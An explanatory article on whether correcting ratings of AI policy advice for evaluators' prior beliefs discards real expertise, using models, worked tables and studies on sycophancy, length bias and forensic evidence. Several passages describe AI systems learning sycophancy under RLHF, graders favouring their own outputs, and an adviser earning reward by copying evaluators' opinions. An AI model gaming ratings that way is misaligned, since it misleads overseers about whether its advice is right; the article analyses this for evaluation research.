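# Whether adjusting for evaluators' prior beliefs removes legitimate expertise

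## How ratings are corrected for what evaluators already believed

Adjustment for prior belief is a statistical correction to ratings of advice. People tend to rate advice higher when it matches what they already thought, so an AI system trained on their ratings can learn to repeat their opinions back to them. To counter this, an analyst records each evaluator's opinion before they see the advice, estimates how much agreement with that opinion raises the rating, and subtracts that amount. This loses little information when the evaluators' opinions are no better than guesses. But experts' opinions are often right, so advice that matches them is often right too, and the correction may remove the effect of their expertise along with that of their bias.

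### Why people rate policy advice

Many tasks need no judge, because a computer program passes or fails its tests and a rain forecast can be compared with the next day's weather. Policy advice has no such check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city cap rent increases, and the city does so. Five years later, an economist can observe rents, construction and vacancies under the cap, but not what they would have been in that city without it. The recommendation was a claim about the difference between the two. Comparable cities sometimes allow an estimate of what would have happened without the cap, but usually years after anyone needed the rating. A one-off strategic decision may have no comparable case at all.

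Automatic scoring does not avoid this problem. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) compares machine-written recommendations with a gold standard and reports that traditional automatic metrics capture factual correctness poorly. Language models used as graders rated the recommendations well, but those based on GPT-4 and Cohere models also scored their own outputs higher than others', and the study then used human evaluation. A match with a reference text shows only that a system's recommendation agrees with the opinion of whoever wrote the reference.

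Because people assign the score, it reflects whatever they bring to the rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a preference label "is not a direct measurement of output quality".

### The panel and the terms

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 150 policy questions, such as whether a city should cap rents or a country should tax sugar. It gives a yes or no to each, with a page of reasons. Each member of a panel of twenty economists reads every answer and scores it from 0 to 10.

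Each economist is an *evaluator*, and the AI system is the *adviser*. An economist's *prior* is what she believed about a question before she saw the advice. *Agreement*, A, is how closely the advice matches that prior, and the *rating*, R, is the score she gives the advice. *Correctness*, T, is how right the advice is, and for the reasons above nobody knows T when the economists give their ratings. Correctness depends only on the advice, but agreement also depends on the economist, so the same advice can agree with half the panel and contradict the rest.

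### The correction, step by step

No published study seems to have run the whole procedure on priors elicited from experts, but its parts are in regular use. The methods for recording priors come from experiments on advice and debate, and the method for subtracting their effect from ratings comes from work on another bias, the preference for long answers.

The economists must state their beliefs before they see the advice, because advice changes beliefs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked how probable it was that each person pictured was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the workings of the AI.) An AI assistant then said whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and the participants answered again. Across some 60,000 pairs of answers, beliefs moved toward the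 AI's recommendation by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an economist reported her prior after reading the advice, the advice would already have shifted it, and her initial agreement with the advice would look higher than it was.

The analyst has to choose how to ask evaluators for their priors. Kovach and colleagues asked for a probability on a slider with no preset value, and paid bonuses under a scoring rule meant to reward truthful reports. The economists' panel cannot copy the bonuses, since paying for accuracy requires knowing the answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between two statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100 before seeing two AI systems debate. Without that earlier answer, nobody could distinguish a judge who was persuaded by the debate from one who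 already knew the answer. The researchers also hid the priors from the debaters. The panel needs the same precaution, because an adviser that can see the priors can copy them.

With yes-or-no priors, the agreement variable A is 1 when the recommendation matches the economist's view and 0 when it does not. With probabilities, A can be the probability she gave to the answer the adviser recommends. If she thought a rent cap was 90% likely to be a mistake and the adviser opposes it, A is 0.9. If she thought it was 55% likely, A is 0.55. Yes-or-no coding gives both cases a 1, and the face experiment suggests that this loses information. Participants' beliefs barely changed when advice confirmed a near-certain prior and changed most when it contradicted one, with smaller changes in between. The experiment measured changes in belief, not ratings, so it supports only a loose inference about the panel.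 A drawback of using probabilities is that equally confident economists may report different numbers, such as 70% and 90%.

**Fitting the slope.** The panel yields 3,000 ratings. The analyst fits a line through them:

R = a + bA + e

Here *a* is the average rating when agreement is 0, *b* is the number of points ratings rise as agreement goes from 0 to 1, and *e* is the difference between the actual rating and the one the line predicts. Using this formula involves several decisions that are easy to miss.

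One choice is which ratings to compare. A pooled regression analyzes all 3,000 together, so some of the difference between high-agreement and low-agreement ratings comes from differences between the recommendations themselves. The analyst can instead give each recommendation its own constant and compare only economists who read the same recommendation with different priors. That holds correctness fixed, but it works only where panel members disagree about the recommendation, and it still misleads if the economists who agree with a sound recommendation are also the ones best able to follow its argument.

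Another question is whether everyone shares one slope. Suppose agreement sways one economist's ratings by 4 points and another's by none. A common slope of 2 leaves half the first economist's bias in place and corrects the second for a bias she does not have. Separate slopes avoid this, but each is estimated from 150 ratings and will be noisier. The slope can also vary by adviser. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which one language model judges the answers of others and tends to favour long ones. They fitted a regression with terms for the model, the length of its answer and the difficulty of the instruction, and gave each model its own length slope. This created a loophole, because a developer could shorten the answers on which its model did badly, and the regression would attribute the poor results to their length and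 adjust the model's score upward. Dubois and colleagues closed the loophole by penalising large length slopes, so that the model term accounted for poor performance first.

The fitted line can also be curved. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also corrected for length, but allowed a curved relation between length and score. For each answer, they estimated the typical score of answers of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length, and subtracted that estimate from the answer's score. The same method could be used for agreement if, say, flatly contradicting evaluators lowered an adviser's rating far more than warmly agreeing with them raised it.

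The adjusted rating is R − bA. Dubois and colleagues describe their version as answering a counterfactual question about what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. For the panel, the equivalent question is what scores the economists would have given if agreement had been the same for every recommendation. With a common straight-line slope, the choice of that shared level (zero, one half or the panel's average) doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it shifts every score by the same amount.

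Suppose two AI systems, Alder and Birch, answer the same questions. Each matches some of the economists' yes-or-no priors, and the fitted slope is 2 points.

| | Average rating | Share of priors matched | Amount subtracted | Adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7.1 | 80% | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Birch | 6.7 | 50% | 1.0 | 5.7 |

Alder wins on the raw ratings and Birch on the adjusted ones. Such reversals happen in practice. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added answer length and formatting to the regression that turns these votes into scores. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May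 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same correction to its own votes. A developer can also use adjusted scores as a training reward, in which case the correction affects what the adviser learns to say. Huang and colleagues ranked 184 language models with corrected scores and also used such scores to label training data.

### Why anyone wants it

The case for correcting ratings starts from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer tunes the original model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people's judgments favour agreement, the scores will too. The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira,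 Benadè and Procaccia (2026) formally derive when training strengthens this tendency.

People seem to reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic system's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic system's, and rated their likelihood of using the sycophantic system again 13% higher.

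Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, recorded 200 people's opinions on three policy topics (plastic bans, a four-day week and content moderation) and their confidence in those opinions. Each person then discussed the topics with one of four versions of the same model. In a separate benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing for other answers, the version told to put accuracy before agreement was 81.9% accurate, against 59.6% for the model with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Participants nonetheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

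The experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement, because the instructions also changed criticism, validation and firmness. More agreement did not always raise ratings. On one benchmark, the most sycophantic version agreed with users' stated views 89.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the uninstructed model, but the two versions' ratings did not differ significantly. With roughly fifty people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, the pattern looks more like a penalty for contradiction than a steady reward for agreement, and a straight line would fit it poorly.

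Some evidence also suggests that agreeable advice does less harm than people fear. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decisions. On average, the advice moved choices away from people's initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts they surveyed had predicted. The advice was still measurably sycophantic, and making it more so weakened the effect. The result is about people's choices, not their ratings of the adviser, so it does not resolve the concern about using ratings as a training signal.

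Users who rate answers to their own questions often reveal their opinions when they ask, whereas an adviser can't see the priors of the economists on the panel. The adviser could still learn what economists usually think and use that to earn their agreement.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of advanced AI, describes the ideal judge of a debate as one with neutral priors. But economists without views on rent control, for example, are hard to find, and those who exist may know little about it. The adjustment is an attempt to compute the scores a neutral panel would have given while keeping the skill of a panel that has opinions.

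### What the slope contains

The slope of 2 points shows that the economists score matching advice higher, but not why. An economist may simply like to see her opinion confirmed, and any correction ought to remove the effect of that preference. She may also have good evidence for her prior, in which case advice that contradicts it is more likely to be wrong, and she marks it down for that reason. Both reactions are part of the *agreement effect*, written γ, which is the change in the rating that agreement causes while the content of the advice stays the same.

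The pooled slope can also pick up the economists' response to what they read. If their priors are usually right, the recommendations that match them are correct more often and may well be better argued. An economist who had forgotten her prior would still score them higher because of what she read. That response is the *reading effect*, β, the part of the rating that follows correctness through the evaluator's reading of the advice. How much of it ends up in the slope depends on *truth-tracking*, ρ, the correlation between agreement and correctness. When β and ρ are both positive, a pooled regression gives a slope *b* larger than γ, and the analyst subtracts some of the reading effect along with the effect of agreement.

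Huang and colleagues state the assumption that would make it safe to subtract the effect of length: among answers of any given lengths, the expected difference in true quality is zero. Li and colleagues concede that length and substance may in fact be correlated, and *Sentiment Control*, a companion correction for the emotional tone of answers, gives the same warning about positivity and quality. For the panel, the equivalent assumption is that advice matching the economists' priors is correct no more often than advice contradicting them. Carro and colleagues deliberately came close to that condition by picking topics outside their judges' expertise and arranging for about half the judges to start from the wrong general belief. In their main debate experiment, only 41.3% of the judges' answers were right before the debate. For economists judging economic policy, the same assumption means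 that their expertise is no help on the questions they are judging.

*Over-adjustment* occurs when a correction removes information about correctness along with bias. In the table of Alder and Birch, if the economists' priors are no better than coin tosses, Alder's extra agreement with them has nothing to do with being right, and Birch may deserve its new place. But if the priors are right 80% of the time, an adviser that was correct on every question would match 80% of them, as Alder does, and one that tossed a coin would match about half, as Birch does. The two cases could have identical ratings, priors and slope, and differ only in T, which the analyst does not have.

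## Why agreement with an informed evaluator is evidence that advice is right

When an economist whose opinions are right more often than chance agrees with the advice she reads, that advice is more likely to be correct, provided the adviser reached the same answer separately. How much more likely depends on how often each of them is right and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The basic result

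Suppose a yes-or-no question, such as whether a city should cap rents, has one right answer. The economist's prior is right with probability *q* and the adviser's recommendation with probability *a* (unrelated to the constant *a* in the fitted line). Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong whether the economist is right or wrong.

With only two possible answers, the economist and the adviser agree when both are right, which has probability *qa*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). The chance that the advice is right, given that they agree, is the first probability as a share of the sum:

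P(right given agreement) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*))

If each is right 70% of the time, 100 questions will on average divide like this:

| | Economist right | Economist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser right** | 49 | 21 |
| **Adviser wrong** | 21 | 9 |

The adviser and the evaluator agree on 58 of the 100 questions, and the adviser is right on 49 of those, or about 84%. They disagree on the other 42, and the adviser is right on half of them. Someone who knew only the adviser's record would have put the chance that the adviser was right at 70% for every question.

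If a coin flip replaces the economist, *q* is 0.5. The adviser is then right in 35 of the 50 cases where the coin matches the advice and in 35 of the 50 where it doesn't, which is 70% either way. The correlation between agreement and correctness, ρ, is zero for the coin and about 0.37 for the economist.

The same result is easier to calculate in odds. The adviser's record gives odds of 7 to 3 that the advice is right. Agreement multiplies those odds by *q*/(1 − *q*), here another 7 to 3, which gives 49 to 9. Disagreement divides them by the same number, which gives even odds.

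Odds also make it easy to account for the economist's confidence. Suppose she is well calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 90% likely turn out true 90% of the time. If she is 90% sure that a rent cap would be a mistake and the adviser opposes the cap, the advice is right with probability 0.95. If she is only 55% sure, the probability is 0.74, barely above what the adviser's record alone would suggest.

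### When both make the same mistakes

Suppose the adviser repeats what the economist thinks. Agreement is then certain, and the advice is right exactly as often as she is, so the probability that it is right stays at *q*. Jeff Kukucka, who writes on bias in forensic science, makes a similar point about fingerprint examination, quoted in Sikorski and Gebharter's *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence* (2025). He argues that an untrained person could probably match fingerprints with respectable accuracy by always following the DNA result, but that it would be absurd to give that person's opinion any independent value.

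Most cases fall between copying and independence. An AI system trained on published economics has absorbed many of the papers that shaped the economists' priors. If an influential paper on rent control is mistaken, the system and the economists may both be wrong for the same reason. In the table below, both parties are 70% accurate, and the correlation between their errors varies.

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | Chance the advice is right when they agree |
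|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 90% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

As the correlation between the adviser's and the economist's errors rises, agreement becomes more common and less informative. When they disagree, the chance that the advice is right is 50%, whatever the correlation. The correlation can also be negative, if the adviser uses methods that tend to fail where the economist's succeed. Agreement then raises the chance that the advice is right above the 84% that applies when the errors are uncorrelated.

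This complicates the case of Alder, the system that matched 80% of the panel's priors. If those priors are right 80% of the time, a perfect adviser would also match 80% of them. But if the economists all hold the same opinions, Alder could match 80% by repeating those opinions on 60% of the questions and tossing a coin on the rest, and it would then be right only 68% of the time.

### Judging an adviser by its conclusions

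So far we have assumed that the adviser's accuracy is known. In practice, an economist reading a new system's advice has to estimate the system's accuracy, and the believability of its conclusions is one of the few pieces of evidence she has.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this inference, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out and compare with a rival. A source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports have no connection with the truth. The listener starts with some probability *h* that a claim is true and some probability *r* that the source is reliable. If a randomiser would assert the claim half the time, then after hearing the source assert it she should trust the source with probability

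*hr* / (*hr* + ½(1 − *r*))

If an economist starts at *r* = 0.5 and hears a claim she thinks is 90% likely, her trust in the source should rise to 64%. If she thinks the claim is 10% likely, her trust should fall to 17%. Even so, by the same model, her belief in the unlikely claim should rise from 10% to 25%, or to 75% if three such sources made it independently. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in the chapter *Testimony*, discuss how a report from several independent witnesses can, in some circumstances, earn more confidence than one that initially seemed more plausible.

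Erik Olsson's rival model also allows for a source that is usually wrong, so that its claims are evidence for the opposite. In both models, the listener trusts a source more after a plausible claim and less after an implausible one. An economist who follows either model will give lower marks to an adviser that contradicts her, even if she doesn't enjoy being agreed with. Those lower marks are part of the agreement effect, γ.

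People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short claims from more and less credible sources. One source, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking Valium for a severe cough. Participants revised their view of a source's reliability depending on how expected its claim was.

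Judging a source by whether its reports fit one's existing beliefs does not always improve accuracy. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who each received ten reports from one source about a single claim, and who revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source after every report. When these listeners began with no idea whether the claim was true, they were about as accurate as a listener who held trust fixed at 0.66. Informative priors helped a listener following Olsson's model to recognise sources that were usually wrong. But when a claim was almost certain to be true, or almost certain to be false, that listener virtually ignored the reports in favour of its prior belief, and it did worse than the fixed-trust listener if the source was very good. An economist with strong opinions may underrate an excellent adviser in the same way, even if her opinions are usually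 right.

Not everything in γ is inference. Koehler's experiments on how prior beliefs affect judgments of studies don't settle this, and neither do most observations of motivated reasoning. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) argues that people who want only the truth may still disagree about which sources are credible. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tried to isolate the part that has nothing to do with plausibility. They gave 101 people reports of invented studies, half of which supported morally offensive conclusions. Participants rated how well the researchers had conducted each study on a five-point scale, and the offensive studies averaged 3.36, compared with 3.76 for the neutral ones. Colombo and colleagues had chosen the claims for similar credibility,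 but in a pre-test, one of the three neutral claims, that breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight, scored 3.85 for credibility, while every offensive claim scored below 2. Some of the gap may therefore reflect sensible doubt. In a second study, paying participants for accuracy did not remove the effect of offensiveness, which is hard to explain if the effect is only a careful estimate of what is true.

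This inference can have bad consequences even when it is sound. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modelled news firms whose customers are fully rational but unsure of each firm's quality. Customers infer that a firm is better when its reports match their expectations, so firms slant their reports toward those expectations to build a reputation, and everyone in the market can end up worse off. The model predicts less slant when customers receive independent evidence of the truth, a check that policy advisers seldom face.

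### Counting the prior twice

A rating that includes an economist's prior may be more accurate and still lead to a worse decision if the person using it counts that prior twice. Suppose a minister asks an economist how likely a recommendation is to be right. She and the adviser are each right 70% of the time, independently. She agrees with the recommendation, so she correctly answers 84%. The minister also has a survey in which she gave her opinion before reading the advice. He treats the survey as new evidence, multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, and arrives at 93%. If she had disagreed with the advice, she would have answered 50%, and the same mistake would have lowered his estimate to 30%.

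Forensic scientists call this problem the criminalist's paradox. A fingerprint examiner who has seen the DNA result can give a more accurate verdict, because DNA analysis is usually more reliable than fingerprint comparison. But the court hears from both experts, so part of the DNA result reaches it twice. Sikorski and Gebharter conclude that the judge should use all the evidence, while the examiner should use only what her own procedure can take as input.

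Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, estimated how much weaker a declared match becomes as evidence when an examiner relaxes her standards because other evidence points to the suspect. He fitted a model to the results of a large test of fingerprint examiners. At the threshold they used, an examiner was about 500 times as likely to declare a match when two prints came from the same person as when they came from different people. Lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation of similarity cut that ratio to about 39.

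Thompson then simulated a simple legal system that combined fingerprints with an eyewitness. In one comparison, relaxing the examiner's standards raised the conviction rate from 62% to 74% among guilty suspects and from 1.6% to 6.3% among innocent ones. Whether this improved the system depended on what share of suspects were guilty. On a scale that treated a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the system's score fell from 77 to 33 when 10% of suspects were guilty and rose from 31 to 47 when 90% were. Lowering the standard for expected conclusions can therefore improve results if the expectations are usually right. Thompson still advises against it, partly because examiners are in a poor position to judge the rest of the case and partly because it harms innocent suspects.

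The paradox depends on what the person combining the reports knows. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, distinguish a decision-maker who treats the reports as independent from one who reasons from how the evidence came about. A minister who knew that the economist's answer already included her prior could leave the survey out, but he might still miss something. In one of their examples, a fingerprint examiner narrowly favours a match, then changes her verdict after learning that the DNA does not match. The court sees two experts agree and acquits a guilty man, whereas an open conflict might have led it to ask for more tests. Similarly, the minister would want to know whether a middling score for a rent-control recommendation meant that the argument was weak, or that it was strong but the economist found the conclusion hard to believe.

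Double counting can also occur within a single reading. Merdes and colleagues point out that when a listener updates after each report on the same claim, a plausible first report raises her trust, and she then gives the second report extra weight. Her final belief can depend on the order of the reports, which they find hard to defend as rational. A page of advice usually contains several arguments for one conclusion, so an economist who reads it from top to bottom could make the same error.

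These are reasons to count the evaluator's prior only once in the decision, not to remove it altogether. If the minister has no survey and the rating is his only source of expert opinion, subtracting the prior leaves it out of his decision entirely.

### Reporting only the strength of the argument

Perhaps the economist was never meant to say whether the advice is right. In some countries, particularly in Europe, a forensic expert may report a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the observed similarity is if two prints have the same source than if they have different sources. The court supplies its own prior and combines the two:

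odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

A fingerprint expert doesn't need to consider whether the suspect confessed. A confession makes guilt more likely, but it doesn't change how similar the prints would be if the suspect had left them, or if he had not. Similarly, an economist evaluating a recommendation on rent control would estimate how much more likely she would be to see this evidence and reasoning if the recommendation were right than if it were wrong. Her opinion of rent control should not influence that estimate, and an analyst who found that it did would have good reason to remove the influence.

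An economist's knowledge does not divide as neatly as the evidence in a criminal case. Thompson explains that an examiner may properly use the fact that a print came from a curved surface, because the surface affects how the print looks. Now suppose an economist knows that a study cited in the advice covered a city with an unusual housing market. That knowledge helped form her prior against the policy, and it also lets her see that the argument is weak. A correction that subtracts everything associated with her prior would remove both the prior's influence and her insight into the argument, although a likelihood ratio ought to include that insight.

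Unlike a judge, who has heard the witnesses and knows far more about the case than the fingerprint examiner does, a city council deciding on a rent cap may know far less about the subject than the economists. In the example where economist and adviser are each right 70% of the time, suppose that the council's own opinion is no better than a coin toss and that it hears only the adviser's recommendation and record. It will believe every recommendation with 70% confidence, when the economist could have told it that some deserve 84% and others 50%. A report on the strength of the argument might recover part of that difference, but only the part that shows in the written argument.

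The council would still need to use its own judgment even if it received a perfectly reported likelihood ratio. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) describes each decision-maker as assessing their own likelihood ratio for the expert's report, using data on how well such experts perform. Researchers can supply those data for fingerprint examiners by testing them on prints whose source the researchers know, but the correct answers are usually missing when economists rate policy advice.

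### Which purposes favour keeping the prior

A rating should include the economists' prior beliefs when someone must decide whether to act on a recommendation and has no other access to what the economists know. If the council can receive two numbers, it is better off getting an economist's prior and her assessment of the argument separately, so it can use each once and see where they conflict. A teacher grading essays, or a developer who wants to know whether a system reasons well regardless of its conclusions, has good reason to exclude the prior, though subtracting the agreement effect is a crude way to do it.

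Agreement with informed economists helps to identify the better advisers if the advisers' errors are independent of the economists', because advisers that are right more often will then also agree with the economists more often. But the difference is small, and an adviser can produce it by copying. Suppose an economist is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. An adviser that improves from 70% to 80% accuracy raises its rate of agreement with her from 58% to 62%. An adviser that stays at 70% but copies her answer on one question in ten also reaches 62%.

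Copying may not be much of a problem in a one-time comparison of finished systems that had no chance to learn the panel's opinions. It is a serious problem if developers use the ratings as a training reward, because a system can then get as much reward by copying the economists' opinions as by learning economics, and copying is probably easier. The more an adviser copies, the more its errors coincide with the economists' and the weaker their agreement is as evidence. In the example, as copying increases, the chance that agreed advice is right falls from 84% back towards 70%.

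## What the subtraction removes

With yes-or-no priors, the slope in a pooled regression is the average rating of advice that matches the economists' views minus the average rating of advice that contradicts them. Subtracting this difference from the ratings of matching advice gives both groups the same average. But advice that matches an informed economist's view is right more often than advice that contradicts it, and the adjusted ratings no longer show that. They can still separate good recommendations from bad ones within each group.

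### Two routes from the facts to the rating

Suppose an adviser tells a city not to cap rents. The advice is right if caps badly reduce the supply of housing and wrong if they do little harm. The facts about rent caps can affect an economist's rating of the advice in two ways. First, an adviser that is right usually has better evidence to cite, and the economist sees that evidence when she reads the advice. Second, the facts can affect her prior. If caps do reduce supply, the studies she read years ago probably showed this, which makes her more likely to oppose caps already, to agree with the advice and to score it higher. Holding her prior constant removes the second effect but not the first.

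A *mediator* is a variable that lies between a cause and its effect. Here, the economist's agreement mediates between the facts and her rating. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, explain that controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect an analyst is trying to measure. They call a variable a "bad control" if adding it to a regression moves the result away from the effect of interest. Controlling for a consequence of the mediator has a similar but weaker effect. An economist's survey answer is a consequence of her real opinion and an imperfect record of it, so controlling for the answer only partly closes the second route.

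Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, warn that it is almost always a bad idea to adjust for variables that come after the cause under study. The economist's prior is such a variable, because she formed it after, and partly because of, the facts that make the advice right or wrong. This mistake is easy to make because she states her prior before she sees the advice, so it looks like a harmless background characteristic, similar to her age.

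Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that whether a control is bad also depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know how well economists judge an argument on the page should hold the prior constant, because only the first route matters for that question. But according to Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation*, a regression coefficient measures an effect that bypasses the mediators only if, roughly, nothing left out of the regression influences both the mediator and the outcome. An economist's competence probably influences both her prior, which is the mediator here, and her reading, so even this narrower use of the correction can go wrong. For someone who wants to know which recommendations are right, both routes carry information.

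### A worked model

To see how much information the correction removes, put correctness T and agreement A on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that ratings follow

R = βT + γA + e

Here β is the reading effect, γ is the agreement effect, and *e* is everything else that affects the rating, such as the economist's mood. Assume *e* has variance σ² and is unrelated to T and A. The correlation between T and A is ρ.

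The analyst doesn't have T, so she regresses R on A alone and gets the slope

b = γ + βρ

The extra term is the part of the reading effect that the slope absorbs. When agreement rises by one standard deviation, correctness rises by an average of ρ standard deviations, and the economist's reading adds βρ to the rating. Subtracting bA from the rating leaves

R − bA = β(T − ρA) + e

The term ρA is the best linear prediction of correctness from agreement alone. The adjusted rating therefore contains the economist's response to the part of correctness that her prior does not predict, plus all of the original noise. Its covariance with correctness is β(1 − ρ²), compared with β + γρ for the raw rating.

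As Chernozhukov and colleagues explain, a standard theorem shows that controlling for a variable in a regression is equivalent to removing what it predicts from both the outcome and the cause, then comparing what remains. An analyst who had T could use this to recover β exactly. But the correction removes the predictable part only from the ratings, so the theorem does not justify it. Users of the adjusted score still want to know about the whole of correctness, including the part the economists had already worked out.

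Suppose β = 0.3, γ = 0.4 and σ² = 0.63. These values are invented, and no study has estimated them for a panel of economists. If ρ = 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.55, of which 0.40 is the agreement effect and 0.15 comes from reading. The raw rating's correlation with correctness is 0.50, and the adjustment lowers it to about 0.27. If ρ = 0, the fitted slope is γ, and the adjustment raises the correlation from about 0.32 to 0.35.

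The table gives the correlation with correctness for several values of ρ. The row for 0.37 corresponds to an economist and an adviser who are each right 70% of the time.

| Truth-tracking, ρ | Raw rating | After subtracting the fitted slope | After subtracting γ only | Best combination of R and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
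| 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The correction starts to do harm when ρ is about 0.08. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, an economist reaches that level when her own yes-or-no opinions are right about 54% of the time, which is a low standard for an expert.

The correction can also reduce accuracy much more than it can improve it. Suppose someone uses the ratings to choose the better of two recommendations, and all the variables are normally distributed. At ρ = 0.5, they would choose correctly in 67% of pairs using the raw ratings and 59% using the adjusted ones. At ρ = 0, the correction raises accuracy only from 60.4% to 61.5%, though a larger γ would increase the gain. The model assumes that advisers don't change their behaviour in response to the scores, so it leaves out the main reason to correct ratings during training.

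The column for subtracting only γ shows what would happen if the analyst knew the agreement effect exactly, perhaps from an experiment that assigned beliefs at random. At ρ = 0.5, the correlation would still fall from 0.50 to 0.35. A better estimate of the slope avoids some of the loss, but in this example more of the loss comes from removing the agreement effect, because that effect brings the economist's informed prior into the rating.

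### The weight that agreement deserves

With the true answers for a sample of recommendations, an analyst could let the data decide how to use agreement, by regressing correctness on both the rating and agreement. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the standard formula for the two weights, which depend only on the correlations among the three variables. In the model, the best score is proportional to R + cA, where

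c = ρσ² / (β(1 − ρ²)) − γ

The last term removes the agreement effect, as the correction is meant to do. The first term adds agreement back as evidence. It grows as the priors track the truth more closely and as the ratings become noisier, because the prior can contribute more when a rating is noisy.

Agreement deserves added weight when the first term is larger than γ, which happens when

ρσ² > βγ(1 − ρ²)

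With the illustrative numbers, this requires ρ to be above about 0.18, which corresponds to an economist who is right about 60% of the time alongside an adviser who is right 70% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, *c* is 1, so the analyst should add one point for each standard deviation of agreement, whereas the correction would subtract 0.55. Adding the point produces a score whose correlation with correctness is about 0.57. When ρ is between 0.08 and 0.18, some subtraction helps, but the fitted slope subtracts too much.

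When ρ is zero, *c* is −0.4, so a variable that carries no information about correctness still gets a sizeable weight. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need to adjust for age to interpret a reading. Agreement plays the same role when a panel's priors are guesses, and this is the case in which the correction works as intended.

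The weight can also mislead in the opposite direction. At ρ = 0.18, it is zero even though agreement is informative, because the economist has already given her prior about the right amount of influence on the rating. Neither adding nor subtracting would improve the score.

Averaging over a panel reduces the noise found in single ratings, which strengthens the case for removing the agreement effect. Suppose all twenty economists hold the same prior on each question and their noise is independent. The average rating then has a σ² of only about 0.03. At ρ = 0.5, its correlation with correctness is 0.79 before any correction. Subtracting the fitted slope lowers this to 0.72, but subtracting γ alone raises it to 0.86. With so little noise, the economists' reading is already a good guide to correctness, and their shared opinion mostly distorts the rating. Real panels fall between this case and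 the single rating because economists also share tastes, such as a weakness for fluent prose, that averaging doesn't remove. For a large panel, it therefore matters a great deal whether the analyst has estimated γ or a slope that also contains βρ.

### Why ratings and priors cannot settle it

All of these recommendations depend on ρ, and the analyst cannot calculate ρ from the ratings and priors alone. Compare two panels with the same reading effect of 0.3:

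| | Informed panel | Uninformed panel |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking, ρ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement effect, γ | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Noise, σ² | 0.63 | 0.6075 |
| Fitted slope | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Variance of the raw ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with correctness, before and after correction | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.36 |

If all the variables are normally distributed, a plot of ratings against agreement looks the same for both panels, and so does every statistic calculated from it. But the correction nearly halves the value of one panel's ratings and raises the value of the other's. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on wages. If nobody measures ability, researchers cannot tell from the data whether education raises wages or whether able people both study longer and earn more.

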